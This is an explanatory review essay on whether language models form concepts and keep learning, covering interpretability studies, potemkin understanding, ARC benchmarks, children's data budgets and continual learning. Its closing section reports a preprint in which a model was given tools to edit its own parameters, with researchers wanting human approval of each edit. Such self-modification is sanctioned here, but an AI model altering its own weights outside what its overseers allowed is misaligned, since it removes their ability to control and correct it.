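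A concept has to be usable in many different thoughts, and Gurnee and colleagues tested this in another experiment. They replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, making the same change each time. All the answers changed to fit China. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, however, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. The swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words. The researchers don't know whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or their method fails to capture how it represents them.

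These representations accounted for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity but had a disproportionate effect on what the model could report. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the global workspace, an idea from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

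The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its models, so outside scrutiny is important. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, including two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that while they were discussing the report with one of its authors, it was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

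### Good answers without good representations

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) argued that a network can produce the right output from badly organised representations. They used small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by calculating the colour at every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the software bred new ones from them. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

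The networks produced almost the same pictures but differed internally. In the bred network for the skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth while leaving the skull recognisable. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representations fractured, because information that belongs together is split up, and entangled, because unrelated parts of the picture affect one another.

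This shows that identical output doesn't guarantee similar representations. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they must handle a vast range of texts, whereas a network can draw one skull without representing mouths in general. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to large models.

Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits learns the physics behind them. They trained a model on simulated paths of planets until it predicted the next positions accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fit these predictions and found one that looked nothing like Newton's law. Other samples of data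 led to different formulas.

The model had apparently learned ways of continuing orbits that didn't carry over to a closely related question. Kepler described the orbits of planets without knowing the law of gravity, so accurate predictions alone don't show that a model has found it. The result is a clear counterexample to the idea that good prediction automatically leads to the underlying law. It contrasts with modular addition, where a compact rule fitted every case and weight decay favoured it. But the result doesn't show that no model could find the law of gravity. This one was trained on positions rather than forces, and further training might have failed to bring out something it did represent.

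### What a representation entitles us to say

Wu asks what else we may conclude if researchers find a good representation and interventions show that the model uses it, and compares someone who can use a map with someone who can make one.

Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes. No test on that map could tell them apart, because they would give the same correct answers to every question about it, including questions nobody had asked before. But if both then received reports of which places are connected in a new area, one might build a new map from the reports while the other kept using the old one.

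Even learning something new can take different forms. A system might be able to follow a new rule when someone states it, but be unable to work out the same rule from examples. Wu separates five achievements, none of which guarantees the further ability next to it:

| What the evidence establishes | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|
| Recognising a thing in different forms | Learning to recognise a new kind of thing |
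| Applying a rule or using a map | Discovering the rule or making the map |
| Learning a rule from a full statement of it | Learning a rule from examples |
| Learning a rule from examples | Choosing which examples to look for |
| Keeping what was learned for some time | Keeping it for longer or in other conditions |

The Othello model and the addition network both belong in the second row. The Othello model uses a representation of the board, but this doesn't show that it could learn the rules of another game by watching people play. Gradient descent found the addition rule over thousands of passes, and the finished network only applies it, so when we say "the network learned to add", we should specify whether we mean during training or afterwards.

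A finished model with fixed parameters can still pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and Wu doesn't claim otherwise. Wu also doesn't require anyone to rediscover a concept in order to have it. By that standard, most people would lack the concept of an atom. But these results concern representations a model already has, so they don't show how well it learns new ones. To test that, researchers have to give the model examples of something new and see what it does with them.

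## Do models apply concepts the way people do?

A teacher can usually tell whether a pupil understands haikus by asking for a definition and an example or two. Developers test language models in much the same way, often with exams written for people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few questions are enough to test a person's understanding but may not be enough to test a model's.

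### Why a short exam works for people

People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and they tend to be consistent about it. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight will give the wrong definition, reject real haikus and accept false ones. Suppose this were the only mistake people ever made about haikus. Then any one of the questions in this table would be enough to find out whether a person understands them:

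| | Define a haiku | Is this 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | right | right | right |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| A possible model | right | right | wrong |

The model in the last row would pass on either of the first two questions and still accept false haikus.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S for which the following is true:

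$$\text{if } f \in F_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*$$

The inference does not hold for a model whose f lies outside $F_h$, because such a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about the concept in other cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were only facades.

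"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to judge examples, write new ones as instructed, and edit text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. It also misjudged about 27.5% of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

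A second test needs no human markers. A model answers an exam question, writes and answers a related question, and marks its answer in a separate query. In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people are third cousins.

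We can check this. The two brothers are great-grandfathers of the people in question. Their parents are therefore great-great-grandparents of both, one generation further back than for second cousins. So "third cousins" is right, but when Claude came to mark the answer, it disagreed. Across nine models, the mark differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. (Some of the answers were wrong on purpose, so a model couldn't do well by approving everything.)

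Many people who can define second cousins would also lose track of the grandfathers, so this example is weak support for the theory that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues give other examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but their main results include no comparison group of people. Reciting a definition is also weak evidence that even a person understands a concept, because a student can memorise it. Mancoridis and colleagues checked this by also requiring models to judge several examples correctly, and found that models which passed this longer test did only modestly better afterwards.

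### Robins and penguins

Psychologists also study how people sort things into categories and which members of a category they find most typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from experiments published in the 1970s. They compared people's judgements of these items with the internal vectors of more than 40 open models. They used only open models because companies don't release the vectors of models such as GPT-5.

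The researchers first grouped each model's nearby vectors together, making as many groups as people had categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers. Size mattered little. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60.

They then compared how close the models' vectors for "robin" and "bird" are with how typical a bird people consider a robin to be. Most of the correlations were below 0.2, where 1 would mean the same ranking. The vectors roughly separated birds from furniture but hardly reflected the human view that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin.

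The study's main claim is about a trade-off. Categories save information by ignoring differences, so coarse categories are cheap but lose detail. Shani and colleagues add up two costs, complexity and spread. For n items in groups of sizes $n_c$,

$$\text{complexity} = \log_2 n - \frac{1}{n}\sum_c n_c \log_2 n_c$$

and the spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Take four birds and four pieces of furniture. Putting all eight in one group costs 0 bits, but the spread is large. Eight groups of one have no spread but cost 3 bits. The two natural groups cost 3 − 2 = 1 bit, with a moderate spread.

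The models' groups had a lower, and so better, total score than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly. But the comparison seems tilted toward the models, because the spread is a distance between vectors and the grouping method works by making that distance small. Human categories would probably do worse on this measure even if people and models understood birds equally well. The weak typicality correlations are better evidence of a difference because they don't have this problem.

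Du and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They gave models three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and had them pick the odd one out. A model that picks the hammer from a lemon, a lime and a hammer is treating the lemon and the lime as most alike. The researchers used 4.7 million of these choices to score each object on 66 dimensions, with the scores fitted to predict which objects the models would keep together. Many of the dimensions had a recognisable meaning, such as being an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions researchers had derived from people's choices.

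The two results conflict less than they seem to. If three objects were drawn at random from 34 categories of equal size, all three would come from the same category only about once in 1,156 draws. Picking the odd one out therefore mostly tests broad similarities, on which Shani and colleagues also found agreement. They found the divergence within categories, as in a choice between a robin, a sparrow and a penguin.

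Du and colleagues also recorded what models chose, while Shani and colleagues measured distances between vectors. A model might well answer that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin even if one particular distance doesn't reflect that. How researchers obtain the vectors also matters. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports on vectors from models that were inferring a concept from examples in the prompt. Those vectors predicted people's judgements well and resembled patterns of activity in the human brain.

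How closely models match people also depends on the aspect of meaning. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 4,442 words. Both models were close to people on aspects such as emotion, but less close on those involving the senses and movement. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5, which the study links to GPT-4's training on images.

### Puzzles made of coloured grids

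Training data contains many examples of birds, haikus and cousins. To test how solvers handle unfamiliar rules, many researchers use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured cells. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by removing the top and bottom objects. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet built the tasks around ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, number and simple geometry.

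The best entry in a 2024 competition scored about 54%. A preview of OpenAI's o3 model then scored 88% on another set of tasks, and current models score close to the maximum on this first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It uses interactive environments in which the solver must find out what to do by trying things. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best model at the time of the release scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

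The foundation also published a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that passes observations to the model, returns its moves and manages what stays in its context. The 62.7% came from a standard harness that favours no developer, and the 99.9% from one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The higher score is valid for Astra with that harness, but comparing it with the 0.50% from March would combine the effects of a better model and a more helpful harness. The foundation therefore treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

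### Right answers from unintended rules

Even a like-for-like score doesn't show which rule a solver used. A group that includes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute investigated this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), they asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

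In one task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. Claude could sort the colours because models usually receive the grids as text, with each colour replaced by a number from 0 to 9. For a row coded 2, 4, 7, both rules give 4. For a row coded 4, 2, 7, the intended rule gives 2, but Claude's gives 4.

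With text input and Python tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got in an earlier study. But about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. In over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the grid matched the stated rule, so the rules probably weren't made up afterwards.

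The human figure is less certain, because nobody could classify about 19% of the rules behind people's right answers. People also saw coloured images rather than numbers. People shown only numbers might sort them too, but nobody has tested this. Still, the result makes a high score weaker evidence of human-like abstraction, because many published scores come from tests that used the same number codes.

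When the models received images, their accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule, instead of overstating it. o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of tasks but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find a rule and still fail to carry it out.

### What still goes wrong in 2026

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the potemkin idea to ARC-AGI-1 and newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving a task in the normal way, a model had to use its rule in five others:

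- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The five models solved between 63% and 89% of 400 public tasks in the normal way, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58% of them. Some of this drop is expected because passing all five tests is harder than passing any one. Gemini's scores on the individual tests ranged from 76% to 88%, and if its failures had been independent, it would have passed all five only 40% of the time. It passed all five 58% of the time because its failures tended to fall on the same tasks.

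The counts in *PotARCin* also allow a closer comparison with the original potemkin test if we include only the tasks where a model had written a program that solved all the original examples. On these tasks, the five models together still misjudged about 7% of pairs, made up a faulty pair 16% of the time, and worked backwards incorrectly 10% of the time. On 50 new tasks designed by the researchers, these rates rose to 19%, 40% and 30%. So models that can state a rule exactly still sometimes fail to apply it, and fail more often on tasks they can't have seen. The researchers kept a new task only if at least one colleague could solve it, but they haven't measured how people do on all five tests.

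In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) varied the grids instead. They generated 1,600 new tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts and tested models whose parameters are public. Each task had three examples and ten test grids, all following the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%. If it had had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of tasks, so it evidently had a reliable method for some tasks. In most of the others, it solved some grids but not all.

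Its accuracy also varied widely by concept. It got 83% of the grids right in tasks about the centre of something, but only 40% for ordering, 36% for telling same from different and 33% for counting. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that showing counts as coloured bars over the grid may have made counting harder. Without human scores on the same grids, it is hard to tell how many of these errors people would share. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, and its high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether it has the same weaknesses.

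### When an error is only different

These studies mostly take human behaviour as the standard. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that this can lead researchers to misjudge models. Researchers may assume that a failure always means the model lacks a competence, when something else may have caused it. They may also dismiss a successful method because people don't use it.

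Some tests require skills beyond the one they are meant to measure. Researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or check which sentence it gives a higher probability. Models often show better grammar on the second test, because they don't also have to answer a question about grammar. In another comparison, people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

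A model may also err because it has too little computation. In one example, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, then needs larger jars because something was too big. The glow sticks must have been too big, but an experimental model preferred "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" only after more. *PotARCin* mostly used low settings for reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 38% of the public tasks when it could reason first and 22% when it couldn't, so more reasoning might have helped the other models too.

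Poor counting may excuse a model's failure on some concept tests but not others. Researchers gave models letter puzzles in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. The models did well with the normal alphabet but worse when the researchers shuffled it. One side concluded that the models couldn't reason by analogy in general, while the other replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which models did badly. That may be a fair excuse in a test of analogy, but it can't be one in the counting tasks of *ConceptARC at Scale*, because counting is the concept being tested. To find out whether poor counting explains the letter-puzzle failures, researchers would have to supply the positions and see whether the models' analogies improved.

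Millière and Rathkopf suggest judging unfamiliar methods by how general and flexible they are. The network that adds by turning numbers into angles passes this test within its narrow task, although no child adds that way. Claude's rule for the middle colour fails, because its answer changes when the arbitrary codes change. If the rule had worked with any codes, it would have been a different way to reach the same answer, and it would be unfair to mark it down for being odd.

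Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, question whether benchmarks meant for people should be the standard for models. The keystone argument partly supports them, and it applies to failures as well as successes. If a person gets an easy question wrong, we expect her to get related questions wrong too, but if a model gets the same question wrong, we may be much less able to predict its other mistakes.

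A model that contradicts itself is a separate case, because no single rule, human or otherwise, fits all its answers. It might lack a stable concept, or it might have one and apply it unreliably. *PotARCin* reports a small experiment that helps to separate these possibilities, using 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. When the model took each of the five tests once more, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When it took a single type of test five times instead, it failed at least once in 20.2%. The difference suggests that some failures depend on how the model has to use the rule. But most would have turned up from repeating the same type of test, which looks more like unreliability than like a concept that works for one purpose and not for another. The balance may be different for rules that GPT-5.4 finds hard, since it could already do these tasks.

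## How much data do AI systems need, and do they learn after training ends?

Critics who deny that machines learn as people do usually mention two differences. A language model trains on far more words than a child ever hears, and its parameters normally stay fixed after release, whereas people keep learning all their lives.

### Counting words

The best-known estimate of how many words a child hears comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about that much language. Its organisers, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), put the number at 2 to 7 million a year in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, including overheard speech. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they rounded up to a training limit of 100 million.

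The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A token of ordinary English averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 25 trillion words. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 3.5 million years to hear that many.

| Learner | Approximate words | Multiple of the BabyLM budget |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by age 12 | 24–84 million | below 1 |
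| BERT, a language model from 2018 | over 3 billion | over 30 |
| Smallest *K2-Horizon* model | 3.8 trillion | 38,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 trillion | 250,000 |

The conversion from tokens to words is rough, particularly for Chinese text and program code. Tokenizers also differ in how many tokens they produce from the same text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, and the same text would have been more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. Such differences can change the ratio by a fifth or so, which is too little to explain a gap of this size.

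The ratio doesn't directly measure sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, because developers use as much data as they think is worthwhile rather than the minimum they need. Warstadt and colleagues described models as using 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children. The gap for V4-Pro is much larger, but this doesn't mean that models have become worse at learning.

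### Is the comparison fair to the machine?

One reply is that evolution gave the child a head start. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that animals, unlike models at the start of pretraining, never begin with a random network. Evolution gives each species a nervous system that makes some things easy to learn, and a schedule for that system's development. On this view, evolution was the child's pretraining, and we should compare childhood with fine-tuning.

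But evolution can't have passed on anything like the content of pretraining. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 6 billion bits. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about a thousand times as much space, even at 4 bits each. Children don't inherit any English words. They probably inherit a good way of learning and some useful expectations, such as that a new word for an object also applies to other objects of the same shape. This helps explain why children need so little data, but it doesn't show that they need more than we thought. The model's design also came from a kind of selection, since engineers have tried many network designs and kept the ones that trained well.

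Another reply is that children get much more than words. If a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and each of the roughly 2 million fibres in her optic nerves carries about one byte per second, she has received about 115 trillion bytes through her eyes. At three or four bytes per token, V4-Pro's training text comes to between 100 and 130 trillion bytes, so the child seems to have received about as much data as the model.

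This calculation depends heavily on the assumed number of bytes per second, and much of what reaches the eye is repetitive. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk, so large amounts of visual data can't be necessary for language. Such data may matter more for learning that cups fall and that water makes things wet, which people seldom write down.

The third reply is that models learn more than children do. A large model can answer questions about tax law, write programs and translate between dozens of languages. No twelve-year-old can do all this, and much of the extra data may be needed for that breadth. If so, a model that only had to learn what a child learns should need far less data.

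### Models with a child's budget

The BabyLM competition tests this idea. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version, mostly from children's books, film subtitles, conversations and simple encyclopedia articles. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. However, entrants could train their models on the same text as many times as they liked. The organisers later judged that hundreds of repetitions were unlike anything in childhood, and since 2025 they have allowed about ten.

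Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report how models did under the new limit. One test, BLiMP, has pairs of sentences such as "these cats sleep" and "these cats sleeps", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Some models trained on about as many words as a child hears did about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn a lot of grammar.

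The same models did much worse on other tests. They fell short of people and the large Llama model on GLUE, a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. They did little better than guessing on a test of everyday knowledge. Charpentier and colleagues describe another study, in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children in recognising when a speaker breaks the rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

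The small models also lack large models' ability to learn a task from a prompt, called in-context learning. For some tests, the organisers first have to train each model further on the task. They considered using prompts alone, but concluded that this ability doesn't develop reliably with so little data. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 90 times the number of words that a child in a talkative family has heard by her third birthday. Yet three-year-olds can learn something about the word "chromium" from hearing it once, in a request for a tray. The wider range of subjects that large models learn can't easily explain this difference, because the child doesn't need that range to learn from one example.

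Several teams tried to make training more like childhood, without much success. Many put easy texts before hard ones, which rarely helped. Changes to the network or the training objective worked better. The winner of the 2024 round, for example, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. When the organisers retrained it under the 2025 limits as a baseline, it scored 43.5 on their combined measure, compared with 39.0 for the best new model trained on 100 million words. Filling in blanks also seems to have worked well in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), where 18 teams competed and the top two systems were of a type usually trained this way.

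Pictures and conversation haven't closed the gap so far. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained with images beat the organisers' baselines, and that none trained with feedback from a larger model beat the best text-only entries. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes models trained on dialogue and then given feedback on their replies. The best of them scored 56.4% on BLiMP, where guessing gets 50% and the baseline scored 72.2%. They did beat the baseline at tracking what was in a set of boxes, by 36% to 28%.

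These results are weak evidence on whether a child's senses help her learn. The BabyLM pictures are still photographs with captions, the 2025 round had only one entry that used them, and none of these models could pick anything up or choose where to look. The challenge has an engineering aim alongside its scientific one, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes, so a team can win with a method that no child could use.

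### Who does the learning?

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik focus more on who chooses the data than on how much there is. They write that AI models, once deployed, "learn essentially nothing". In their view, developers have outsourced learning to human experts, who collect the data, choose the loss function, arrange the stages of training and start again when the model goes out of date. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, chooses how to learn about it. She may bang it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else it could do.

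This matters because the world keeps changing and always contains rare cases that the training data lacked. Engineers can fine-tune a model for new surroundings, but the model can't do this itself.

Dupoux and colleagues propose a design with three parts. One of them, System A, learns from observation. Six-month-old infants, for instance, can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their ability to distinguish monkey faces. Pretraining is also learning from observation. Learning this way works well with huge amounts of data, but somebody has to supply the data, and a learner that only observes has trouble telling causes from correlations.

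System B learns from action, as a child does when she learns to walk by trying and falling over. In reinforcement learning, the aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the next, and so on. γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. A system can use this method to discover solutions that nobody has shown it, but it usually needs a great many attempts and a well-defined reward.

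The two kinds of learning could improve each other. System B could use System A's predictions to simulate actions before taking them. System A's prediction errors could also serve as a reward for exploring, leading System B to the experiences that would improve System A most. MuZero, the game-playing program, already combines prediction with action, but its engineers decided in advance how the parts would interact.

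System M, for "meta-control", would make these decisions instead. It would monitor a few summary signals, such as uncertainty, surprise and energy level, and connect or disconnect System A, System B and a memory of past episodes. It wouldn't process sights or movements itself. If uncertainty were high, it might switch to exploring. During something like sleep, it would shut off the senses and muscles and replay memories for Systems A and B to learn from.

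Getting these systems started is difficult because System A needs the data that System B's actions provide, System B needs System A's representations to act sensibly, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues suggest copying evolution. A search over many simulated lifetimes would find good starting states and a fixed set of rules for System M, and the agent would learn on its own within each lifetime.

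They call this a blueprint and haven't built the complete system, so we can't tell whether it would work or whether it needs a separate controller. I find their diagnosis more convincing than the remedy, but it conflates the claim that a released model stops learning with the claim that engineers direct whatever learning it does. If a company retrained its model every night on the day's conversations, the first claim would be false, but engineers would still direct the learning.

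In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a system that learns from human text will struggle to go beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn mainly from their own actions, in one stream of experience that continues for months or years rather than in short, separate conversations. Rewards would come from measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of an answer. For example, a health assistant could track someone's sleep over many months and adjust its advice based on what had worked.

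Learning from action would give a model knowledge that isn't in any text, and programs have already found new strategies in games this way. But it usually takes far more attempts than people need. A program can get those attempts in Go by playing millions of games against itself, but a health assistant can't observe millions of nights of a patient's sleep. Learning from action might therefore remove the dependence on human text without reducing the number of examples a model needs to the number a person needs.

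### Why new learning can erase the old

Developers could keep training a model after its release, since the arithmetic is the same as it was before. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new ruins what a network has already learned.

Suppose a model has two inputs and two parameters, y = ax₁ + bx₂, where a and b are both 1. It correctly gives 2 for the inputs (1, 1). We then train it only on a new example, in which the inputs (1, 0) should also give 2. The model initially gives 1, so gradient descent raises a to 2. It doesn't change b, because b's input is zero and b therefore has no effect on the output. The model now gets the new example right, but it gives 3 for (1, 1).

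The model could have got both examples right with a = 2 and b = 0, and gradient descent finds these values if it trains on the two examples together. When it trains on the new example alone, the loss doesn't include the error on the old one. The same thing happens in a large network, where many skills share the same parameters.

To protect old knowledge, developers can mix old data with the new, but this takes more computing resources as the old data accumulates. They can also slow down changes to the parameters on which earlier tasks depend most, or add new parameters for new material. Each method has drawbacks, such as using more computation or memory, or making it harder for the system to learn the next thing. People forget too, but an English speaker who learns Spanish doesn't usually forget English.

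### Learning without retraining

A model in use can adapt in several ways, which differ in what they change and in how long the change lasts.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The vectors computed for later tokens | While the examples stay in the context | Everything the examples taught |
| Stored notes | Files outside the model | Until someone deletes them | Whatever the system doesn't save or fails to look up |
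| Test-time training | Parameters, temporarily | Often a single task | The update itself, on purpose |
| Continual training | Parameters, for good | Until later training overwrites it | Possibly older skills |

In-context learning is the quickest of these, but people dispute whether it counts as learning. It meets Mitchell's definition but not the psychology textbook's, because it doesn't last. Some people with severe amnesia can follow a conversation and use what they have just heard, although they will have forgotten it an hour later. I would say that such a person, like a model, learns something during the conversation, but not in the way other people do. The model's ability to learn from examples came from training, but I don't think that disqualifies it, since children's ability to learn came from evolution.

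Longer contexts make the distinction less sharp. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, which is as many as a child hears in six weeks to four and a half months. If everything a worker learned in her first month on a job fitted into the context, a model might not need to change its parameters to do that job. DeepSeek's report nevertheless describes learning during use as a paradigm for the future.

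Stored notes last longer, but keeping them doesn't necessarily improve a system. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that pile up logs and documents and are often "no better on day 500" than at the start. Notes also work best for what people can put into words. A cook can write down a recipe more easily than how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough.

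*Learning, Fast and Slow*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes a method that updates both the text in a model's context and the model's parameters. Developers use written feedback to improve the text so that it holds the details of a task, while reinforcement learning changes the parameters more gradually. On reasoning tasks, this method needed as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning alone did. The model's outputs also stayed closer to those of the original model, so it forgot less and adapted better to the next task. This suggests that keeping some lessons out of the parameters can help.

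### Models that change their own parameters

Test-time training changes a model's parameters without producing lasting knowledge. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC. For each puzzle, they made extra training examples by transforming the given ones, for instance by rotating the grids. They briefly trained the model on these examples, had it attempt the puzzle, and then discarded the update. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of a public set of puzzles, far more than it solved without the extra training. But it started each puzzle with the same parameters, so it kept nothing it had learned from earlier ones.

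SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to make lasting changes to a model. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for notes that help it answer questions about the passage later without seeing it. The model answered 47.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. However, when it studied one passage after another, it did progressively worse on the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

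In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method, which they compare to sleep, that targets forgetting more directly. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in short-term components while it is in use. It then goes offline and transfers the information to previously dormant parameters to avoid overwriting old knowledge. In a further stage called dreaming, it generates examples that mix material from different fields and trains on a selection of them.

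Behrouz and Mirrokni tested this on translation into a series of languages new to the model. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model forget the earlier languages, while with the sleep method its performance hardly dropped. The result is promising and addresses the right problem, but learning a short series of languages is very different from doing years of varied work. The method also only partly answers Dupoux and colleagues' complaint, because people still set the rules for when and how the model trains.

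In a preprint from November 2026, a model had more control over the changes. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own parameters, some marked answers to mathematics problems, and tools for editing but not for training. The model could test a change up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. In eight sessions it submitted three edits. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4 points, and the third made no significant difference.

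Each session started from the original parameters, so the gains didn't build on one another. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. Nobody appears to have replicated the work, and the researchers want a person to approve every altered model.

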